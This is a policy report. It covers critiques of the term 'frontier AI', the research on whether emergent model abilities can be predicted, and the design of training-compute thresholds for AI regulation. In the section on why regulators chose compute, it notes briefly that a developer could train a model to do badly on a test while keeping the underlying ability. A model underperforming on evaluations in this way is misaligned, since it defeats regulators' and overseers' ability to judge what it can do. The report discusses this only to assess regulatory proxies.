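Some critics object to the term "frontier AI" however it is defined. In *The harms of terminology*, published in *AI and Ethics*, Helfrich (2024) called for people to reject it.

One complaint is that it draws attention away from the harm AI does now and towards future disasters. PoliticsHome's *AI has a racism and sexism problem*, an opinion piece from before the Bletchley summit, argued that the threats already exist: biased training data, discriminatory facial recognition and energy-intensive supply chains. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, quoted in Making Science Public, saw no evidence of an existential threat and pointed to inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance.

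These critics are right that a frontier law would do little about such systems, which are often narrow and can do harm without being advanced. But other laws can cover them. Maldonado would have frontier laws govern how companies build the most capable models, and laws on discrimination and surveillance govern how people use AI of any kind. That answers the legal objection but not the political one, because a summit that discusses frontier models has less time for other systems.

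People concerned about AI's present harms can also want rules for the strongest models. AlgorithmWatch, which works mainly on AI's current effects, complains that talk of superintelligence gets outsized attention "while highly capable models already demand urgent governance". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* defends looking ahead, provided that people consider only futures they can reasonably understand from what they know about AI and society today.

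In *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024), Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier object to the word "frontier" because of its history. They argue that Americans used the idea of a frontier to excuse taking land from the people who lived there, and that it now encourages AI companies to break rules and leave others with the consequences. They compare the use of copyrighted text for training to the gold miners of 1840s California, who trespassed on public land and were still allowed to claim the minerals and exploit the water. They also cite OpenAI's use of Kenyan workers, who earned little more than a dollar an hour for reviewing violent and abusive material.

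The practices they describe are worth objecting to under any name, and it is hard to tell how much the name contributes to them. "Frontier" also has a plainer sense. Making Science Public cites the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which defines the adjective as being at the cutting edge of research or technology and gives a 1955 example about guided missiles. The early Chinese uses of "frontier AI" seem to have this sense, and the settlement of the American West is unlikely to explain them. Still, Making Science Public links this sense to the same American mythology, so the two may not be entirely separate.

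The third complaint is that the term suits the leading companies. It flatters them, and a firm that helps to define the frontier also helps to decide which rules apply there. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at those firms, acknowledge that regulators need expertise held largely by private companies, so the rules may end up favouring industry, and that a licensing system could concentrate power among licence holders. They recommend institutions that can limit private influence, and detailed advice from academics and civil society before any of their proposals take effect. But the label also brings the leading companies duties that their smaller competitors escape.

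Renaming the category would not remove the companies' influence over it. The EU avoids the word "frontier" in its legal term, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", but its definition of high-impact capabilities still depends on the most advanced models, which a handful of companies make.

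## Emergent abilities: whether capabilities appear suddenly and can be predicted

Lawmakers would find a fixed threshold much easier to defend if they knew what a model can do at each level of training compute. They could find the level at which a dangerous ability begins and put the threshold just below it. Since 2022 researchers have argued over whether such levels exist and whether anyone can find them in advance. They call the abilities in question "emergent", a word that covers at least three different claims:

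- Abilities jump: as developers train larger models, skill at a task stays near zero and then rises steeply.
- Abilities are unpredictable: nobody can tell from existing models when a later one will gain a particular skill.
- Abilities are unforeseen: a model has a skill that nobody tested for, whether or not it arrived suddenly.

Whether a capability appears suddenly is a separate question from whether it can be predicted. Water boils abruptly but at a known temperature, and a skill that grows slowly can still surprise people who never measured it.

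### The evidence from 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They wrote that nobody could therefore predict such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models. They traced the general idea of emergence to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

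These abilities were surprising because another measure of progress, called loss, improves so regularly. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is high when it gave the true next token a low probability. Average loss falls smoothly as training compute grows. Researchers call such regular curves scaling laws, and they have traced this one over more than seven orders of magnitude.

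Wei and colleagues collected results from earlier papers and plotted each model's score on particular tasks against its training compute. Most of the tasks used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question, and the model gets no further training.

One task was to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models and Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 2 × 10^22 FLOP for GPT-3 and 10^23 FLOP for LaMDA.

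Another task was Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than chance, and neither did DeepMind's Chinchilla, at about 5 × 10^23. GPT-3's developers suspected its architecture or training objective and suggested trying a different design. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind, with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it beat chance. This is a good example of unpredictability, because the people who knew GPT-3 best had misjudged what would fix the problem. It is weaker evidence of a sudden jump, because only one model scored above chance.

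The abilities in the survey appeared at very different scales.

| Ability | Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after extra training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 9 × 10^19 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2 × 10^22 |
| Mathematical word problems, reasoning step by step | LaMDA | 1 × 10^23 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
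| Truthful answers to misleading questions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 5 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

All of this is history now. Even PaLM used only a quarter of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

The figures also apply only to particular models, and Wei and colleagues noted that no ability has a fixed scale. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 benchmarks, a mid-sized PaLM model beat chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, even though the PaLM model had fewer parameters and used less training compute. Better data or differences in design may explain the result, but nobody ran the experiments to find out because they would have cost too much.

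### How scoring can produce a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps result from scoring methods that make smooth improvement look sudden.

The argument starts from the scaling law. Suppose that loss falls with the number of parameters N as a power law:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

The exact formula doesn't matter as long as the decline is smooth. A model's loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, so that probability is

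p = exp(−loss(N))

and it rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and the scorer accepts only an exact match. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability of an exact answer = p^L

A metric that gives partial credit could instead count the wrong tokens. The average count is L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. For a ten-token answer, the two scores look like this:

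| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Wrong tokens, on average | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

For a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two wrong tokens on average, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. But the first improvement adds about three percentage points to the exact-match score, and the second adds about 32. A researcher who recorded only exact answers would think the model had suddenly learned the task.

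Small tests make this worse. On a test of 100 questions, a model with p = 0.5 will usually get no answers exactly right, so it appears to have no ability when it has a little. Having only a few large models to plot adds to the effect because the points in between are missing.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent. For example, a model that fails to carry a one may also get the next digit wrong. They treat p^L as an approximation and check whether real scores follow it.

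Multiple-choice tests have a different problem. A model scores one on a question if it gives the right option the highest probability, and zero otherwise. If the probability of the right option rises from 30% to 34% while its closest rival drops from 36% to 33%, the score goes from zero to one. This explains a jump on a single question better than a jump on a whole test, because the total would jump only if many questions switched at about the same model scale.

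### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted as correct, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size. When the researchers rescored the same answers by the number of edits needed to correct them, performance improved steadily with size. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance. Exact scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

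The researchers next examined BIG-Bench, where at most five of the 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. This would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics anyway. In a more direct test that avoids this problem, the researchers took tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped under multiple-choice grading. The jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth.

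Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters also seemed to improve suddenly when they got credit only for labelling several images in a row correctly.

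These experiments show that scoring can create a jump and that it did create some famous ones. They can't show that it created all of them, and Schaeffer and colleagues state that they do not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities. The publicity was bolder, with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reporting Schaeffer as saying that people could perhaps put this particular worry to rest.

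### Thresholds that survive a change of score

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, loss improved even among small models whose ordinary scores hadn't. But they doubted that a lack of partial credit fully explained the sudden jumps in scores, since some occurred on classification tasks, which don't call for long answers that could be partly right.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides the best evidence for a real threshold. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared them by loss instead of size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight of the 12 test sets, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start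 as loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2.

Du and colleagues then rescored the exam questions with smooth measures and still found the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before models reached the threshold, but Du and colleagues convincingly attribute this to models becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning the right ones. A model that gives each of four options a 25% probability scores 0.75, and models that had not reached the threshold did no better than that. Something similar may have happened with LaMDA, in which case its smooth Brier curves are weaker evidence against emergence than they appear to be.

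Still, Du and colleagues found that scores began to climb gradually, rather than jump, once loss dropped below 2.2. Lawmakers could not simply write 2.2 into a statute, because loss depends on the training text and on how a developer divides it into tokens, so figures from different companies are not comparable.

### The same training run can turn out differently

Most scaling graphs show one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models at each size, varying only the random seed, a number that fixes a model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees its data.

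In one experiment, researchers trained small models on addition with numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A graph with one seed per size could therefore show either a jump or a steady climb, depending on the seeds. The two groups remained when the researchers measured loss instead of exact answers, so the scoring method did not cause the split.

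No model below a certain size succeeded, and the first successes appeared abruptly. That size was well below the one at which most models succeeded. So there may be a real threshold, but at a different size from the one a graph of single runs would show.

Zhao and colleagues could not train large models hundreds of times, so they took two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family, scrambled the final layers and retrained them with 80 random seeds on a mixture that was 10% exam questions. Runs of the model with half a billion parameters again split into two groups. One scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in multiple-choice format, and the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. The model with 1.5 billion parameters reliably scored at or above chance. Much of what emerged was the ability to answer in the required format, which is less alarming than a sudden gain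 in knowledge of biology.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds that abilities appear abruptly, at varying points in training, and on average sooner in larger models. An ability appears as the model learns which earlier parts of the text to draw on for the task. When the researchers copied this learned pattern of attention into an earlier version of the same model, the ability appeared ahead of time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, adds that an ability can appear suddenly even while the mechanism behind it develops gradually, so testing a half-trained model gives limited assurance about the finished one.

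Most of these experiments used small models, and nobody has trained a frontier model 200 times to measure how often it learns a given skill. But if the pattern holds at that scale, two companies could use the same training method and the same amount of compute, and only one company's model would learn the skill.

### When only the whole answer counts

Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a jump comes from the scoring, it may still matter. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure people care about is often all-or-nothing. For example, a program with one wrong line may not run, and a cyberattack that needs ten steps fails if any one of them goes wrong.

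On this reading, p^L is the chance of succeeding at a real task. If a model completes each step of a ten-step attack 70% of the time, the whole attack works about 3% of the time. At 90% per step, it works about 35% of the time. A smooth improvement at each step can therefore turn a tool that almost never works for an attacker into one that works about a third of the time.

Real attackers can also retry. Suppose that software around the model detects each failed step and lets the model retry it once, with the same chance of success. A 70% success rate per step becomes 91%, and the ten-step attack works about 39% of the time. This improvement takes no extra training compute, and a threshold based on what the model could do alone would not reflect it.

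Schaeffer and colleagues partly accept this point, since they write that the best metric depends on human preferences. Their advice to use smooth scores is good for forecasting, but a regulator would also want all-or-nothing scores to judge when an ability becomes dangerous.

### Attempts at prediction

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) presents one of the more successful prediction methods. The researchers collected benchmark scores for 77 public models rather than training their own. The models came from 21 families, each a series, such as Llama 2, that a developer trains in several sizes by the same recipe. Scores on different benchmarks rose and fell together so closely that three underlying variables accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly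 80% by itself.

They then linked compute to ability, and ability to success on a new task:

S ≈ θ_f · log C + ν_f

accuracy ≈ σ(b · S + a)

Here C is training compute, S stands for the three ability numbers, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The values θ_f and ν_f differ between families because some developers get more ability from each FLOP. The values a and b depend only on the task.

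Ruan and colleagues tried this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They fitted the curves to weaker models and accurately predicted the scores of stronger ones. The supposed jumps turned out to be steep but smooth curves. Such a curve is easy to mistake for a jump when there are only five models spread over many orders of magnitude.

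To guard against overfitting to past models, they registered their forecasts in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts held, but predictions from training FLOP alone were much worse, probably because the same amount of compute yields different levels of ability in different model families. This weakens the case for any law that applies one compute threshold to every developer.

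The method works best when some existing models already score slightly above chance. Snell and colleagues took on the harder case, in which every available model is still guessing. They described an ability with a hinge-shaped curve:

performance = A · max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the ability begins, and A sets how fast it improves after that. They found that fine-tuning a model on a task shifts E so that weaker models begin to succeed, and that more training examples shift it further. By measuring this shift for different numbers of examples, they could extrapolate to the loss at which a model would begin to succeed with only the few examples in a prompt.

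The researchers fitted the curve to models with 3 billion parameters and checked it on models with 7 and 13 billion. How far ahead they could predict varied by task.

| Task | How far ahead the method worked, in training compute |
|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 4.3 times |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 times |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times |

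The method can predict new abilities, but only a short way ahead. With a fourfold lead, predicting what will appear at 10^26 FLOP requires a model trained with at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which looked ahead across about a thousandfold increase in compute but only for skills that smaller models had already begun to show. Snell and colleagues' method also needs training examples for the task, so a forecaster has to know which ability to look for.

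Other results suggest that task scores are often hard to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) showed a simple trend in scores as loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

Small changes in method also changed the results. Performance on common-sense questions scaled irregularly in one group's experiments and smoothly in another's, although the groups shared several training sets and differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Measuring loss on a different text could even reverse which of two training sets seemed better.

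The 61% includes every task that departed from a simple trend, even those that followed the S-shaped curve Ruan and colleagues used successfully, so it isn't the share of abilities that can't be predicted. In one case, the trend was missing only because the models compared were too similar. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may solve the problem, and all three soon helped develop one. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict how a model's scores would develop, without assuming any particular curve. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

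An average error that low is useful for planning a training run, but a single dangerous skill could be among the tasks with the largest errors.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tries to predict when an ability will appear during training. It uses 466 small training runs that show "grokking", in which a model first memorises its examples and only much later learns the general rule. The findings are more mixed than the title suggests. Methods that relied on a single warning sign gave false alarms on runs that only resembled grokking. One promising family of methods failed a test that the researchers had specified in advance. Forecasts tuned under one set of training conditions lost their calibration under another, a serious limitation for frontier AI because developers keep changing how they train.

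The dispute has narrowed, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Some of the early jumps resulted from how models were scored, while some thresholds remain under every score that researchers have tried. Forecasters do well on familiar tasks where weaker models show the first signs of skill. They do much worse when every model still scores at chance, and they have no method for predicting a skill that nobody has thought of.

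### What this means for a fixed threshold

Sudden jumps in capability are a problem for a fixed compute threshold because they happen at different levels of compute in different models. GPT-3 and LaMDA learned the same arithmetic at levels of compute about five times apart, and PaLM learned some tasks with less compute than models that failed at them. If a jump always came at the same known level, lawmakers could set a threshold more easily than for a capability that improves gradually, where any cutoff is partly arbitrary. For example, if every model learned to design a pathogen at exactly 3 × 10^25 FLOP, they could set the threshold at 2 × 10^25.

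Unpredictability is a bigger problem because it forces lawmakers to add a safety margin. Suppose forecasters expect a dangerous skill to appear at 8 × 10^25 FLOP but could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction. A cautious legislature would set the threshold at 2 × 10^25. If the skill appears at 3.2 × 10^26, the law will have covered models without the skill across a sixteenfold range of compute. Better forecasts would allow a smaller margin, and the work since 2024 suggests they are possible for skills that researchers can name and test.

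Smooth average progress does not make individual skills predictable, because a smooth average can consist entirely of jumps. Suppose there are 50 skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. As training compute rises from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, models gain the skills one at a time, at even intervals on a logarithmic scale. The average score climbs from 0 to 100 in two-point steps and looks almost like a straight line. If one of the skills is guiding a novice through making a deadly virus, a regulator could predict that the average will be 50 at 10^25 FLOP, but could not tell from it whether the virus skill is among the 25 that the model has or the 25 that it lacks. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a serious hypothesis along these lines, in which networks learn from text in discrete pieces and larger networks learn more of them.

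Knowing that the dangerous skill itself improves smoothly would not be enough either, because someone would still have to decide how much of it is too much. In a ten-step task, a model needs to get each step right about 74% of the time to succeed once in 20 attempts, and about 93% of the time to succeed in half of them. Whether the law should apply at the first level or the second is a judgement about acceptable risk, which cannot be read off a scaling curve. The length of the task also matters, because a model that gets 90% of steps right succeeds at ten steps about a third of the time and at 50 steps about once in 200 attempts.

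Unforeseen abilities are the hardest problem for any fixed threshold, because they can appear whether or not models improve smoothly. Wei and colleagues thought that probably nobody knew the full range of tasks that language models could perform from a prompt. Developers can also bring out hidden abilities with further training after the main run. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent studies in which this further training left models with similar training FLOP performing very differently.

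Lawmakers can use a compute threshold to decide which developers must test for abilities of this kind, but not to mark where danger begins. They would need to require some of that testing after release, because some abilities are discovered only then. OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later researchers reported that a GPT-3 model could work through problems step by step if the prompt simply asked it to, with no worked examples.

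## Training compute as a fixed threshold

A compute threshold works only if developers can calculate their own totals and regulators can check them. For a language model, one line of arithmetic gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting a token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards through the calculation to find how each parameter should change takes about four.

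Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This puts the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the American one of 10^26. The formula leaves out some operations, mainly those that relate distant parts of a long text to each other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a more detailed figure of 4.06 × 10^25, which differs from the formula's result by only about 6%.

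A regulator can also start from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds of training × share of peak achieved

Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. During training, chips usually run at between 20% and 60% of their peak speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40%, Meta's cluster would have needed about 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a normal length for a large training run.

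Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 pairs of estimates and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean. A 1.4-fold error matters only for models close to the threshold.

### What counts towards the total

Deciding which operations to include is harder. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for any one token, its training compute should be calculated from the 40 billion. Using all 400 billion would overstate the total tenfold.

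Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, has traditionally taken nearly all the training compute. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests or reason through problems. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more compute, and because many companies might fine-tune the same model, which would then have to be re-measured each time.

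That advice was soon out of date. Heim also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, which includes post-training by default. One reason was that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20% of its R1 model's compute for post-training. Heim and his co-authors concede that they would probably not have expected this a year earlier.

Erben and colleagues would count every operation that directly updates the final model's parameters, as well as the compute used to produce training material that depends on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute.

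Language models now learn partly in a similar way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. Generating and grading the attempts also takes compute. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a language model of that name, follows the European Commission's hardware method and counts 32 extra chips that ran a second model to grade the answers.

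Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used for abandoned experiments and for generating training text with AI that any other developer could reuse. But Recital 111 of the EU AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts. Two developers with identical training runs could therefore report different totals, and a developer whose model was near the threshold would have a reason to prefer the narrower reading.

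### Why regulators chose compute

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available starting point because no other measure combines so many practical advantages. For example, developers can estimate it before training starts. According to Erben and colleagues, developers become confident in their estimates between a few days and two weeks before pre-training, when they commit their hardware. Estimates made several months earlier are much less certain.

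Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the underlying ability, but using less compute with the same training method would generally produce a worse model.

Outsiders can check a model's training compute without learning how the model works. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the customer's training compute. The check is weaker when the developer owns the data centre, or when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group. European regulators also face limits on their jurisdiction, since about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

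Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting chips would cost about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one of 10^26. They used an optimistic rental price and left out the cost of staff and experiments.

Training compute is only loosely linked to capability, and capability is only loosely linked to risk. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

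### A first filter, and where to put it

For that reason, they would use a threshold only to decide which models deserve a closer look. A developer whose model exceeded it would notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needed. The developer might have to take some precautions in the meantime, such as protecting the model from theft, but could drop them if the model turned out to be harmless. American environmental regulators similarly check first whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and study the ecological risk in detail only if it does.

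*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise rejects using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Cruder measures should have lighter consequences. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that a duty to register a large model imposes little burden even if the model proves harmless, whereas a ban on releasing it would require carefully weighing costs and benefits. It suggests that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

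A legislature still has to choose a number. Heim and Koessler describe three options, with the ranges that applied in mid-2024.

| Position of the threshold | Range in 2024 (FLOP) | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the frontier | 10^26 to 10^27 | Concentrates on new models with unknown abilities | May miss dangerous models that already exist |
| At the frontier | 10^25 to 10^26 | Lets governments check companies' claims about today's best models | Covers some models that prove harmless |
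| Below the frontier | 10^24 to 10^25 | Leaves a wide margin of safety | Burdens many developers of harmless models |

President Biden's 2023 order took the first option and the EU the second. But a fixed threshold falls relative to the frontier as training runs grow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate the frontier rises tenfold in about 17 months, so a threshold set above the frontier is soon level with it, and about 17 months later is only a tenth of it.

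Biden's order set a threshold of 10^26 operations. The first model known to have passed it, xAI's Grok 3, came out less than 16 months later, in February 2025.

### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it believes took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The mid-2025 version has 33 models. It rates nine of the estimates as high-precision, including those for Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The other 24 are low-precision or speculative, because most leading developers do not publish the figures needed to calculate training compute.

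When Epoch AI knows too little about a model's training, it often estimates the training compute from benchmark scores. On models whose compute it knew, this method was off by an average factor of 2.2. For example, it put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A further 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch could not rule out that they exceeded it. This difficulty affects journalists, researchers and rival companies, but not a regulator that can demand the figures.

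Published counts also differ because they have different dates and rules for what counts as a model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects only "notable" models, such as those widely used, highly cited or the best of their time. It counts each large training run once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which was made from V3, are one entry. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) makes a separate projection for the end of 2028.

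| Source | Date the count applies to | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | July 2024 | At least 4, perhaps a handful more | None officially reported |
| Epoch AI's list | Mid-2025 | 33 | 2, one of them speculative |
| Epoch AI's projection | Start of 2027 | Not given here | About 30 (range 10 to 80) |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | End of 2028 | 165 | 81 |
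| Epoch AI's projection | Start of 2030 | Not given here | Over 200 (range 61 to 528) |

The ranges come from scenarios in which investment in AI stalls or booms. Other forecasts are even less certain. Erben and colleagues' projections for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007.

However, the number of models above the threshold rises in all the forecasts, and most of the added models will not be frontier models in any relative sense. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, more than 200 models have passed 10^26 by 2030, but only about 11 of the models released that year use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run.

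Erben and colleagues therefore advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26. They wanted it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for officials to examine properly. On Epoch's mid-2025 list, the change would have reduced the number of models above the threshold from 33 to two. Under Epoch's middle projection, 10 models would exceed 10^26 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Even the new threshold would therefore have served its purpose for only about a year, which is presumably why Erben and colleagues also recommended a review every six months.

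### Cheaper training pulls the other way

The number of models above a fixed threshold grows because developers spend more compute. Meanwhile, models below it become more capable, because researchers find better designs and training methods. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

If g is 3, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three years later. A developer could then reproduce it without reaching even the EU's threshold.

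The true rate of efficiency improvement is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, citing research from 2024. Over three years, the low end would reduce 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^25, and the high end would reduce it to about 4.6 × 10^23. A newer paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), puts 179 models on a common scale of ability and estimates that efficiency is improving somewhat faster than earlier work suggested, though broadly in line with it.

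*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason not to extend these rates too confidently. An earlier estimate put the total gain over a decade at 22,000 times, or about 2.7 times a year. The paper could account for a gain of only about 3,360 times, and only at large scale. For models trained with around 10^16 FLOP, the gain could be as low as 20 times. At 2023 compute levels, 72% of the measured progress (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, and most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. If progress depends on a few large discoveries, a regulator might see little change for years and then find its threshold badly out of date.

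A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful for identifying frontier models as training budgets rise and methods improve. This table assumes that each year the largest training run grows fivefold and efficiency improves threefold.

| Year | Largest training run (FLOP) | Compute needed to match the best model of year 0 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
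| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

By year 3, a legislature would need to have raised its threshold about 125-fold to cover only the newest models, or lowered it 27-fold to keep covering models with the abilities of year 0. A threshold still at 10^26 serves neither aim, because it covers many models far from the frontier and misses new ones that match the best of year 0.

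Heim and Koessler see reasons to either raise or lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues favour keeping it focused on frontier models. They would lower it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many older models, and they would use other rules to address the spread of known abilities. This approach is sensible, provided those other rules are written.

### Abilities that training compute does not show

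Distillation lets a developer gain capability without supplying most of the compute behind it. Suppose a company trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, and a 405-billion-parameter teacher provides probabilities for every token. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The teacher only makes predictions, which takes two operations per parameter per token, but it is so much larger that it uses about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

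Under the rule Erben and colleagues propose, the compute used for the teacher's predictions counts, but the compute used for its original training does not. The total is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is some 14 times the student's own training compute but only a sixth of the EU's threshold. If the teacher had instead generated a reusable set of practice problems, none of the compute it used would count.

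Reinforcement learning is less of a problem in principle, because it is part of training and a threshold can include it. But a law that counted only pre-training would leave out all the compute used for reinforcement learning, which is growing fast. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much of this compute for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

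A training threshold is harder to apply to models that spend extra compute on answering. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 write out long chains of working before they reply, and they tend to do better with longer ones. The training total includes none of this inference compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a threshold could therefore become as powerful as models above it. But returns eventually level off. A model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it.

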